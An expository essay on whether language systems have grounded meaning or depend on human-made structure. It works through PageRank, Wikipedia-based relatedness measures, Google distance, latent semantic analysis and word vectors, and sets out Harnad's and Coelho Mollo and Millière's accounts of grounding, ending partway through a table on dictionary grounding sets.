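# Grounded meaning and dependence on human-made structure in language systems

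## The question and the ideas it rests on

Someone who wants to know what to do about a snakebite can use a search engine or ask a nurse who has treated one. The search engine ranks pages partly by counting the links that point to them, which is the idea behind Google's PageRank. Each link exists because somebody judged a page worth pointing to, so the count depends on people's judgements of pages and not on direct observation of snakebites. The nurse has seen the swelling spread up an arm, given antivenom and watched patients get better or worse. Both may well give the same advice, and the search engine's may be better, since it draws on the judgement of thousands of people, some of them toxicologists.

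Links are one example of human-made structure, meaning regularities in data that exist because people made judgements. Other examples are the categories of an encyclopedia, the labels on photographs and the wording of ordinary text. Much of the success of search engines, databases of concepts and large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece) comes from such structure. The nurse also has grounding, the general name for whatever connects a system's words or internal states to things outside the system.

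Arguments about machines and meaning tend to conflate two claims. The difference claim is that using human-made structure differs in kind from having words with grounded meaning. The prediction claim is that a system that depends on human-made structure will fail when that structure is missing, changed or manipulated, in cases where a system with its own connection to the subject would cope.

The difference claim and the prediction claim could each be true without the other. Imagine medical records so complete, and so promptly corrected, that a program working from them never gives a wrong answer about snakebite. The word "snakebite" might still mean nothing in the program, in which case the difference claim would be true and the prediction claim false. Now suppose that the program's word is about snakebites in exactly the sense that the nurse's word is. The program would still do badly on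 a snake that nobody had written about, and an outdated first-aid page would still rank highly as long as the old links to it remained. Dependence on the records would explain those failures without any difference in kind, so the prediction claim would be true and the difference claim false.

The nurse is not a pure case of grounding, since most of what she knows about venom came from textbooks and colleagues. She too would make mistakes if she moved to a country with unfamiliar snakes. Failure after a change is therefore only weak evidence that a system lacks grounding, unless we know how a grounded person would have done in the same situation.

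### Terms

The form of an expression is its letters or sounds, and its meaning is what a speaker of the language understands by it. The form "adder" has two meanings, a snake and a circuit that adds numbers. Reference is the relation between a word, or an internal state of a system, and the thing in the world it is about. Phrases with different meanings can have the same reference. "The adder" and "the only venomous snake native to Britain" refer to the same animals, but a person can understand both phrases without knowing that they do.

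Training on text means adjusting the numbers inside a program until it predicts text well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the procedure. The program receives the beginning of a passage, say "The snake bit the", and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might follow. If the passage goes on with "farmer", a small correction to the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, makes "farmer" more probable in that context and the alternatives less so. Repeated over hundreds of billions of words, this yields a program that can estimate the probability of a whole passage by multiplying its guesses together:

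P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each step is the token that actually comes next. But people chose the words in the text, so everything the program learns from at this stage is human-made structure. A text-only model is a language model trained this way, without images, sound or action.

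An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, so placed that items used alike lie close together. In the simplest version the numbers are counts. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from Leiden University, give an example in which "cherry" turns up near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice. Suppose that "strawberry" scores 60 and 1 on the same two words, and "keyboard" 1 and 60. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

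cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine compares the proportions of the counts and ignores their size, so a rare word can score as very similar to a common one. It is 0.9999 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and 0.02 for "cherry" and "keyboard". The calculation groups the two fruits using only information about which words occur near which others, which linguists call distributional information. Language models learn their lists during training instead of counting, and they compute a new list for each occurrence of a word, so "bank" gets one embedding beside "river" and another beside "money".

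A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an example from work by Keyon Vafa and his co-workers. A model trained on records of Manhattan taxi rides could predict the next turn of a route almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map they reconstructed from the model's predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

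A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. For example, the number of links to a page on snakebite can stand in for how much a patient should trust the page. In the taxi experiment, accuracy on the next turn was a poor proxy for whether the model had a coherent map of the city, though it had looked like a fair one.

### The dictionary and the room

The best-known form of the difference claim comes from a thought experiment in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In his example, the dictionary defines "zebra" with the characters for "horse" and "stripes". The learner looks up "horse", finds more characters, and looks those up in turn, but never connects any of them to an actual animal.

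Learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar. Harnad argues that they can do it because they already have a first language and experience of the world, and can make good guesses about what an ancient people would have wanted to write down. He thinks the task becomes impossible for a learner who has none of this and must learn Chinese as a first language. In his view, a purely symbolic program is in the same position, because it manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on their shapes. People can interpret the tokens as being about horses, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how the interpretation could belong to the system itself.

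Looking words up works for a reader who already knows enough of the defining words by some other means. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how large that starting vocabulary needs to be. In Harnad's example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes by sight could identify a zebra at first meeting from the dictionary entry alone. The argument therefore allows that people can learn a great deal from verbal description, and requires only that some words be connected to the world by something other than words. This fits the nurse, who can read about a viper she has never seen because she knows what fangs and swelling are.

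In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The learner has access only to symbols and to relations among symbols.
2. Relations among symbols do not settle what any of the symbols is about.
3. So the learner cannot find out what the symbols are about.

Nearly all of the later dispute concerns step 2. In a footnote, Harnad extends his conclusion from a dictionary to the entire body of Chinese literature, including computer programs, which closely resembles the training data of a present-day language model. But he asserts this more than he argues for it, and a whole literature contains vast numbers of examples of words in use, while a dictionary has few. Specialists disagree about whether that is enough. van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half thought that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

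Harnad's 1990 argument was aimed at symbolic programs. He held that neural networks, which learn by adjusting weighted connections between simple units, escape the problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. He proposed using them to link names to sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an analogous problem arises for the embeddings in language models, even though these models are neural networks. A word's embedding is not arbitrary as a written character is, because statistical patterns in language shape it, but a text-only model still has only those patterns to go on. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" that the literature often mixes up, and they are more hopeful than Harnad about one of them, the sense in which an internal state is about a particular thing regardless of how an outside interpreter reads it.

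The dictionary example builds on an earlier thought experiment. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for handing out certain characters in response to others. People outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

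Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are faultless, so the room is a case of difference without failure. If his argument works, it supports the difference claim but not the prediction claim. A critic therefore cannot use it to explain why a chatbot got something wrong.

Harnad's position on the prediction claim is less clear-cut. He wrote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who want to model the mind, and that if symbols alone can produce all the performance engineers want, they need not mean anything to the machine. But he also expected ungrounded programs to make errors that reveal their lack of grounding. He described a program that answers questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then turns out to lack the information that a telephone does not vanish when somebody hangs up and leaves the room. He called such errors "howlers" and distinguished them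 from the gaps in knowledge that people have. Programmers could patch each one, but he thought the number of howlers was probably unlimited for practical purposes, because every patch only adds more symbols.

This version of the prediction claim is testable. The telephone is now a weak example, because ordinary text often describes telephones that stay where they are, and a language model can learn the regularity from those descriptions. The general method has held up better. Researchers can look for mistakes that nobody with experience of the thing would make, and check whether a model keeps making them as it is trained on more text.

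### Systems that have more than text

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from text-only models, but the leading systems of 2026 are no longer text-only. Van Duijn and colleagues use "language model" for systems that process images, computer code and commands to other software as well as prose. Training on images often relies on captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a method in which the program learns to predict whether a picture and a caption belong together, and ends up with nearby embeddings for pictures and sentences with related content. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score for the result and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. With tools, a model can search the web or write code, run it and receive the result.

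Tool use challenges the dictionary argument most directly. An agent (a model set up to take actions and respond to their effects) that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received feedback on the word "delete" that did not come from anyone's description of deleting. van Duijn and colleagues accept that this is the kind of connection sceptics had asked for, but they point out that the feedback reaches the model mostly as text in its context window (the material it is currently working on). It changes the model's parameters only if developers use records of the agent's actions for further training. They knew of no experiment on whether acting in this way changes what a model represents internally. Training on captioned images adds human-made structure along with the pictures, because people wrote the captions.

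Evidence about text-only models therefore applies only partly to current systems, and successes carry over more securely than failures. If a text-only model recovers some fact about the world, then text was enough for that fact, and adding pictures to later training doesn't change that. A model that fails, however, may have lacked exactly what the newer training supplies, and the only way to find out is to repeat the experiment on a system that has had that training.

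## How language systems use structure that people made

The methods below are ordered roughly by how deliberately people made the structure they use, from structure made on purpose to structure left behind while doing something else. Someone who links to a web page about snakebite chooses to send readers there, and an encyclopedia editor who starts an article on snakebite decides that the topic deserves one. A program can also learn that the words "snake" and "farmer" are related by counting sentences that happen to mention both, even though the people who wrote those sentences made no decision about how the words are related.

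### Links between pages

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes Google when it was a Stanford University prototype covering 24 million pages. Search engines that relied on matching keywords returned many low-quality results. One major engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing a picture and a three-word insult, because it favoured very short pages containing little besides the query. Directories maintained by people, such as Yahoo's, handled popular topics well but were expensive to build and slow to improve. PageRank uses links that people have already made as something like an editor's judgement, so no one has to be paid to rate pages.

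If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, the rank of A is:

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

C(T) is the number of links on page T, N is the number of pages, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. A link from a high-ranking page adds more to a page's rank than one from an obscure page, and a page with many links divides its influence among them. (Brin and Page printed the first term as 1 − d, but they also stated that all the ranks add up to one, which requires dividing that term by N.) A page's rank is the share of time a surfer would spend there if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

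Take three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d at 0.85, the ranks have to satisfy three equations:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The program starts by giving every page a rank of one third, then applies the equations repeatedly. After one pass, the ranks of A, B and C are 0.333, 0.192 and 0.475, and they eventually settle at about 0.388, 0.215 and 0.397. A and B each have one incoming link, but A ranks much higher because its link comes from C, which has the highest rank and links only to A.

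Renaming the three pages "snakebite", "antivenom" and "football", in any order, would not change the equations or the ranks. Google's program computed ranks from a list of links, stored as pairs of document numbers, and didn't use the pages' titles or text. Even replacing all the text with random letters would leave the ranks the same, as long as the links stayed. The calculation also treats paid links the same as any others.

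Google did use words to find the pages that match a query. It also credited the clickable text of a link to the page the link pointed to, because that text often describes the page better than the page's own text does. This allowed Google to return images, programs and pages that it had never downloaded. Brin and Page noticed that the engine could even return a page that had never existed if links pointed to it, since other people's descriptions were enough to put a page in the results. They could usually prevent this by sorting the results.

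### Curated concepts

Explicit semantic analysis uses the decisions of encyclopedia editors. Gabrilovich and Markovitch introduced the method in 2007 and explain it at length in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014). It treats each Wikipedia article as one concept and represents the meaning of a word as a list of numbers that measure how strongly the word is associated with each concept. The headline "Bernanke takes charge" shares few words with most writing about central banks, but the method connects it to the articles on the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan and inflation.

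The weight of word i in article j is:

weight(i, j) = (1 + log count(i, j)) × log(n / dfᵢ)

Here count(i, j) is how often the word occurs in the article, n is the number of articles and dfᵢ is the number of articles that contain the word. If the word does not occur in the article, the weight is zero. Gabrilovich and Markovitch used a 2005 copy of Wikipedia, which had 171,332 articles after they removed very short and poorly connected ones. A word that occurs ten times in an article and appears in 1,000 articles gets a weight of about 17, using natural logarithms. If it appeared in 100,000 articles instead, its weight would be 1.8. After adjusting for length, the program represents a longer text by averaging the lists of its words and compares two texts by the cosine between their lists.

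Averaging also resolves some ambiguities. The list for "mouse" has high weights on articles about rodents and computers, and the list for "screen" has high weights on articles about window screens and computer screens. In "I purchased a mouse and a screen", both words have high weights on the computing articles, so those articles have the highest weights in the average.

The articles record their editors' judgements about what counts as a topic and which text belongs under it. The method ignores word order, so "the snake bit the farmer" and "the farmer bit the snake" have the same representation. It also treats the articles as what Gabrilovich and Markovitch call "atomic concepts", with titles that serve only as labels for human readers. They describe these concepts as "grounded in human cognition". This is a fair description of where the concepts come from, but the grounding is in the people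 who wrote the articles, and the program has only columns of weights.

The usual test for such methods is a set of 353 pairs of nouns. Between 13 and 16 people rated each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (very closely related). Researchers measure how well a program's ranking of the pairs correlates with the average human ranking, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Explicit semantic analysis reached 0.75, while ratings from different groups of people typically correlate at around 0.9.

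Milne and Witten (2008), in *An effective, low-cost measure of semantic relatedness obtained from Wikipedia links*, tried to do without the text of the articles. If A is the set of articles that link to article a, B the set that link to b, and W the whole of Wikipedia, their main measure is:

distance(a, b) = (log max(|A|, |B|) − log |A ∩ B|) / (log |W| − log min(|A|, |B|))

The vertical bars mean the number of articles in a set, and A ∩ B is the set of articles that link to both. The distance is 0 if exactly the same articles link to a and b, and 1 if the overlap is no larger than chance would produce. Milne and Witten average this with a second score, which compares each article's outgoing links.

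The program also uses links to get from words to articles. When Wikipedia's editors link the word "Israel", 95% of the links lead to the country, 2% to the football team and 0.1% to a township in Ohio. The program uses these percentages to judge which sense is most likely. If the other word in the pair is informative, as "car" is for "jaguar", it can lead the program to choose a less common sense.

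Milne and Witten expected a measure based on links to need less computation than explicit semantic analysis and also to be more accurate, because people make each link by hand between two definite topics. It did need less computation, but it scored 0.69 against 0.75 for explicit semantic analysis, partly because some words had no suitable article. Wikipedia had no article on the concept of defeat, for example, and links with that word led only to particular battles. Explicit semantic analysis handles such words better because it only needs them to occur in the text of some articles. The link measure scored 0.78 on a sample of 50 pairs that by chance contained no such words, though Milne and Witten had also used that sample to tune the method, which must have helped.

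The published scores on the 353 pairs do not favour the most deliberate kinds of structure:

| Method | Structure it uses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | A network of word meanings built by experts | 0.35 |
| WikiRelate | Wikipedia's category tree | 0.50 |
| Roget's Thesaurus | Groups of related words compiled by hand | 0.55 |
| Latent semantic analysis | Plain text of an encyclopedia | 0.56 |
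| Milne and Witten | Links between Wikipedia articles | 0.69 |
| Explicit semantic analysis | Wikipedia's text, divided by article | 0.75 |

Quantity probably explains much of this ordering, since people write far more text than they classify. Milne and Witten report that an average Wikipedia article had 34 outgoing and 34 incoming links but belonged to only three categories.

There is also some doubt about whether the division into concepts helps at all. In *Collection-Relative Representations*, Stein and Anderka (2009) repeated a companion test, which used people's ratings of how similar short news reports were, with Wikipedia and with other collections in its place. The correlation with those ratings was 0.781 with Wikipedia and 0.777 when they randomly merged articles in groups of ten, so that no document was about a single topic. It rose to 0.800 with Reuters news stories, which nobody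 had organised as an encyclopedia. Even lists of random numbers gave 0.717.

The result for the random lists is less damaging than it sounds, because comparing the words in the two reports directly, with no outside collection, also gives 0.717. The random lists added nothing. But this baseline is a problem for the original claim. Gabrilovich and Markovitch had cited results between 0.1 and 0.5 for word comparison on the same reports, which made the gain from Wikipedia look much larger than it is against 0.717. Most of the remaining gain came from giving rare words more weight, since Wikipedia scored only 0.732 without that step. These tests used whole news reports, so they don't show what would happen with single words, where direct comparison is useless because "car" and "jaguar" have no words in common. For longer texts, at least, the useful human-made structure seems to be the writing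 itself rather than its division into topics.

### Watson and Toronto

In February 2011, IBM's program Watson played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against two human champions. One clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

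David Ferrucci, who led the project at IBM, explained the mistake in a question-and-answer session for PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011). Watson had assigned 14% confidence to Toronto and 11% to Chicago. It would not have answered in an ordinary round, but the final round required an answer. It gave the category little weight because *Jeopardy!* categories are often misleading. The answer to a clue under "U.S. Cities" may be "shuffleboard" or "the Erie Canal", so the category name can "only weakly suggest" the answer, Ferrucci wrote in a blog post quoted in eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*. Watson then found more wartime evidence for Toronto, through its Lester Pearson airport. There are also several Torontos in the United States, and the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League.

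Ferrucci's account suggests that Watson made this mistake because it gave too little weight to evidence about which country each city was in, rather than because it didn't know what a city is, as in Harnad's howlers. Watson did have that evidence, since it put Chicago first when the clue began "This U.S. city". But it had learned from past clues that category names are unreliable, a rule that worked well on average and failed on a clue where the category mattered. A human contestant also knows that Toronto is in Canada mostly from books and maps, so the contestant's advantage here had little to do with having been there.

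### Counts of web pages

Editors and quiz writers at least sort things into categories. Cilibrasi and Vitányi, in *The Google Similarity Distance*, dispensed with sorting and used only the number of pages that a search engine reports for a query. They hoped that although most web pages are of low quality, their sheer number would make the errors cancel out. If f(x) is the number of pages that contain the word x, f(x, y) the number that contain both words, and N the number of pages in the index, the distance is:

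NGD(x, y) = (max(log f(x), log f(y)) − log f(x, y)) / (log N − min(log f(x), log f(y)))

Milne and Witten adapted their formula from the normalized Google distance, which counts pages that contain a word instead of articles that link to a topic. In Cilibrasi and Vitányi's example, Google reported 46,700,000 pages for "horse", 12,200,000 for "rider" and 2,630,000 for both, out of 8,058,044,651 pages in total. The distance is log(46.7/2.63) divided by log(8,058/12.2), or 2.877/6.493, which is 0.443. If the two words were spread over the web independently, the distance would be 1 and about 71,000 pages would contain both, 1/37 of the number Google reported.

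When Google's index was half as large, the same calculation gave 0.460. Cilibrasi and Vitányi take this stability as a sign that the number reflects how people use the words rather than an accident of the index. They also trained a program to sort words into categories using these distances, and its choices matched those of WordNet's experts 87% of the time on average.

A page count records that somebody used two words in the same document. The count is the same whether the document says that horses need riders or that this horse has never had one, and however far apart the two words are on the page. As a result, opposites such as "true" and "false" tend to come out as similar, as Cilibrasi and Vitányi point out. The 353-pair test would not reveal this weakness, because its instructions told the human raters to count opposites as similar. A high correlation on that test shows that a program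 agrees with people about which words go together, but it is little evidence of whether the program can tell what either word is true of.

### Reworded queries

People who search the web also leave traces without writing any pages. Levy's *Wired* article *How Google's Algorithm Rules the Web* (2010) reports how Google learned synonyms from its users. Amit Singhal, a senior engineer at Google, told Levy that people who searched for "pictures of dogs" often tried again with "pictures of puppies". Google's system inferred from this that the two words might be interchangeable. It learned in a similar way that boiling water is hot.

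The judgement recorded here is a user's feeling that a search has failed and that a different word may work better. The signal is noisy because someone who replaces "dogs" with "cats" may have changed their mind. The system also wrongly treated "hot dog" as the same as "boiling puppy", because it had learned that "dog" was close to "puppy" and "hot" was close to "boiling".

Both substitutions are reasonable in the searches they came from. The mistake was to apply them word by word to a phrase whose meaning does not come from its separate words. According to Levy, Google fixed the problem in late 2002 by analysing which words occur near each other in its billions of stored pages. "Hot dog" appeared near "bread", "mustard" and "baseball games", which do not usually appear near "puppies". The same method lets the engine read "bio" as "biography" in "Gandhi bio" and as "biological" in "bio warfare".

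The boiling puppy is a better example of a howler than Toronto is, because anyone who had eaten a hot dog would know better. But Google fixed it with more text, and the fix was general, covering millions of other terms if Levy's account is right. This is a single example from a company describing its own success, so it does not refute Harnad's expectation that the patching would never end, but it shows that a howler can be fixed without giving the system any contact with actual hot dogs.

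### Plain text and word vectors

Levy traces Google's repair to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word lies in its use. Linguists call the idea behind the repair the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Zellig Harris developed it in 1954, and J. R. Firth summed it up in 1957 as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". In its modest version, a word's contexts are good evidence about its meaning, while in its bold version the pattern of contexts is the meaning. All the methods in this section can work even if only the modest version is true.

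Latent semantic analysis, which scored 0.56 in the table above, was an early application of the hypothesis. It starts with a table that counts how often each word (row) occurs in each document (column). A mathematical procedure called singular value decomposition then replaces the thousands of columns with a much smaller number that preserve as much of the pattern as possible. This compression gives similar rows to words with similar neighbours, even if the words never occur in the same document. For example, "antivenom" and "antivenin" are two names for the same drug, but most writers use only one of them, so a count of shared documents would make them look less related than they are. Because both occur alongside "snake", "bite" and "hospital", their rows are nearly alike after compression.

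Gabrilovich and Markovitch contrast the "latent" concepts of latent semantic analysis with the explicit concepts of their own method, explicit semantic analysis. Both methods start with much the same table of words and documents. Explicit semantic analysis keeps one column per article, so an editor can say what each column stands for. Latent semantic analysis combines the columns into new ones whose meanings nobody chose in advance.

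From 2013 researchers increasingly obtained word vectors, meaning embeddings with one fixed list of numbers per word, by training a program to make predictions. In one popular method, the program sees a real pair consisting of a word and one of its neighbours, along with several false pairs in which the neighbour is a random word. It adjusts its lists of numbers until it can tell the real pairs from the false ones. This looks quite different from counting. In 2014, however, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg (no connection with the *Wired* article) proved that the method aims at a quantity that anyone could calculate from counts:

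w · c = log( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ) − log k

The left side multiplies w, the list for a word, by c, the list for a neighbour, entry by entry and adds up the products. On the right, the fraction is how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and k is the number of false pairs for each real one. For "horse" and "rider", with whole pages as contexts, the fraction is the 37 from the page counts above, and its logarithm is about 3.6. The lists can match these values exactly only if they are long enough. With a few hundred numbers per word, they can only approximate the values, a form of compression much like latent semantic analysis.

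The proof shows that a program that learns by prediction, through thousands of small corrections, can end up with a compressed table of word counts, even though its training doesn't look like counting.

### Whether language models continue the series

Language models also learn by prediction, and one can argue that they extend these methods. The simplest language model predicts each word from the one before it. Its best estimate of the probability that "bit" follows "snake" is the number of times "snake bit" occurs divided by the number of times "snake" occurs, which is another page-count method. Longer contexts make the counts more specific without changing what the training rewards. A model gets the best possible training score when its probabilities match how often people continue a passage in each possible way. On this view, a large model differs from latent semantic analysis in the quality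 of its estimates, and it estimates only facts about what people write.

The main reason to doubt that a language model predicts by counting is that most long passages never appear in its training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, and even ten trillion tokens of training text contain only a tiny fraction of them. Nearly every passage that a user types is therefore new, and the model must predict what follows using a procedure that generalizes from the passages it has seen. Brin and Page wrote down the formula for PageRank, and Cilibrasi and Vitányi wrote down the formula for their distance, but nobody chose the language model's procedure in advance. Training searches an enormous range of possible computations for one that predicts well. Some of those computations may resemble the processes that led people to write what they did.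 For example, a program that adds will predict a text full of sums better than one that remembers sums.

Language models also use word order, which most of the earlier methods discard, so they can distinguish a snake biting a farmer from a farmer biting a snake. They produce sentences, which can be true or false, while the other methods produce scores that measure only how strongly two things are associated. Levy and Goldberg's proof does not settle the matter, because it covers models with one fixed list of numbers per word, and a language model computes a new list each time a word occurs.

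Language models seem to be continuous with older methods in their data but not in their computation. A model trained only on text gets all of its information about snakes from people who wrote about them, just as PageRank gets all of its information about pages from people who linked to them. If the writers had been wrong about which bites are dangerous, better computation would not give the model access to the snakes themselves. But knowing that the data are word sequences doesn't tell us what the trained program represents, just as knowing that a detective has only witness statements doesn't tell us that the detective's conclusions are about statements. The prediction claim depends mainly on the data, so the older methods are a fair guide to what can go wrong with language models on that claim. They are a poor guide to the difference claim, because a formula that uses only links or page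 counts rules out in advance much of what a language model might have learned to do.

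## What it means for a word to be grounded

A nurse connects the word "snake" with animals she has seen, with other words such as "venom" and "fang", and with facts she learned in training. Each connection is an example of one of the five kinds of grounding that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish, and a system can have some kinds without the others.

### Five notions

Referential grounding is whatever makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably so does a map of Paris. Some cells in the visual part of the brain fire when an edge is in view, and on the main philosophical theories they represent edges. Smoke has no referential grounding because it isn't about the fire, even though an observer can infer a fire from it.

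Coelho Mollo and Millière define sensorimotor grounding as a link inside a system between a word and the system's own sensory or motor states. Someone who has played football connects "football" with the look of a pitch, the sound of the ball and the movement of kicking. A text-only model has no such states, so it lacks this kind of grounding by definition.

Relational grounding connects words to other words. A learner who accepts that bachelors are unmarried men can infer that a married man is not a bachelor. Word vectors have a statistical version of it. A sorting machine whose only word is "apple", which it prints whenever an apple passes its camera, has no relational grounding.

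Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. When a caller says an adder has bitten him and a nurse asks what the snake looked like, they are settling which animal they are talking about. A printed first-aid leaflet has no communicative grounding, because its text stays the same when a reader misunderstands it.

Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, used a collection of medical facts and rules to find diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms. The normalized Google distance lacks epistemic grounding because it uses page counts for "horse" and "rider" but no facts about horses or riders.

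### Why reference comes first

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that only referential grounding addresses Harnad's problem. Suppose a system links the word "football" to a stored image. This link does not explain what makes the image an image of a football. If the image represents footballs because it resembles them, then the resemblance, not the link, connects the system to the world.

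They reject the other candidates for similar reasons. Many different networks of words are internally consistent, so consistency cannot pick out the one that fits our world. Two speakers can agree on what they mean only if each already means something by their words. MYCIN's facts and rules are also symbols, so they need a connection to patients and bacteria just as the words do. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that these candidates fail but argues that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

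A thought experiment separates sensorimotor grounding from referential grounding. Millions of people are fitted at birth with an implant that records everything they perceive and do, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its word "football" would be richly linked to sights, sounds and movements. Yet the network would have learned only from recordings of other people's lives, much as a text-only model learns only from their writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the network's sensorimotor grounding does not settle whether its states are about footballs. They concede that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

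In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. First, a state of the system must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected that state because carrying the information helped the system to persist or reproduce. The second condition makes error possible. An edge-detecting cell that fires when there is no edge is in error because evolution selected it to detect edges, whereas smoke from a smoke machine is not an error because smoke was never selected to indicate fire.

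Neither condition involves images or a body, so Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that these are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without them.

The argument by elimination succeeds against sensorimotor grounding partly because it relies on a narrow definition. If sensorimotor grounding is only a link between two internal states, it cannot by itself connect a word to the world. Harnad's own proposal includes more than such a link.

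### Harnad's account: learning to sort things

Harnad begins with two human abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is the ability to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. Identification is the ability to call an animal a horse rather than a mule or a donkey.

Harnad proposes that the mind discriminates using iconic representations, which are copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These copies are not enough to identify a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend gradually into the shapes of mules and donkeys. The learner has to filter them, keeping only the features that reliably distinguish horses from animals they might be confused with. This filtering produces a categorical representation, which the word "horse" names.

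People learn most of these filters by trial and error. Someone who falls ill from mushrooms she picked gets feedback that depends on the mushrooms themselves. If she learns to avoid the poisonous ones, some state of her brain carries information about poisonous mushrooms, and learning has preserved that state because the information was useful. Her case seems to meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. So they disagree with Harnad less than the elimination suggests, and mainly about whether the learner's own senses must be involved.

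As in the zebra example, definitions can then extend grounding from some words to others. Anyone who already knows "striped", "grey" and "mushroom" can learn from a friend that the striped grey mushrooms are poisonous, which is safer than learning it by eating them. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, calls learning from experience direct grounding and learning from words indirect grounding.

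He argues that ChatGPT, like a dictionary, can give its users indirect grounding while having none of its own. A dictionary's words depend on the experience of the people who compiled it. On this view, a text-only model trained on a thousand good definitions of "zebra" has no more grounding for the word than one trained on none, because it had no grounded words to start from.

Harnad connects the account to two versions of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes T2 if nobody can distinguish its use of language from a person's, however long the conversation lasts. To pass T3, a machine must also do what people can do with the things its words refer to, so a T3 robot that talks about mushrooms could also pick them. Harnad thinks a machine could pass T2 without any grounding. He also thinks Searle's Chinese room argument works only against T2. Searle could run a conversational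 program by hand, but he could not become the robot that way, because seeing and picking mushrooms takes more than computation.

Even Harnad does not think passing T3 would settle whether a machine understands. He holds that understanding a sentence also feels like something, and that nobody knows how or why a machine with all the right abilities would have that feeling.

### How few words could be enough

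In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, studied the structure of four English dictionaries to find out how many words would need direct grounding. They treated a dictionary as a network in which an arrow runs from each word in a definition to the word being defined, and ignored words such as "if" and "of", which do not name anything.

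A toy dictionary with six entries shows how this works:

| Word | Definition | Words that count |
|---|---|---|
| alive | like an animal | animal |
| animal | something alive | alive |
| snake | an animal with a fang | animal, fang |
| fang | something on a snake | snake |
| bite | what a fang is for | fang |
| snakebite | the bite of a snake | bite, snake |

A reader who knows only "animal" can look up "alive", but she can't learn any more words, because the definition of "snake" uses "fang" and the definition of "fang" uses "snake". If she also knows snakes by sight, she can learn "fang", then "bite", then "snakebite". "Animal" and "snake" together form a grounding set, a set of words from which a reader can learn all the others by looking them up. One word is not enough because the dictionary contains two separate circles of definitions, alive–animal and snake–fang, and she has to know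 a word in each.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* proves that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. If the reader knows no word in a circle, she cannot learn any of its words from their definitions, because each definition uses another word in the circle. If she knows a word in every circle, the unknown words form no circles among themselves, so she can learn them in an order where each definition uses only words she already knows. Mathematicians call such a set a feedback vertex set. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, which means that the computing time of every known method can become impractical as the network grows.

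Most dictionaries contain many words that make no difference to the answer, so the researchers removed those first. They deleted every word that appeared in no definition, and repeated this until no such words remained. In the toy dictionary, "snakebite" goes first and "bite" second, since only the definition of "snakebite" used it. The four remaining words are the kernel. A dictionary has only one kernel, but it can have many smallest grounding sets. The toy dictionary has four, because a set can pair either word from one circle with either word from the other.

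The results for the real dictionaries were:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
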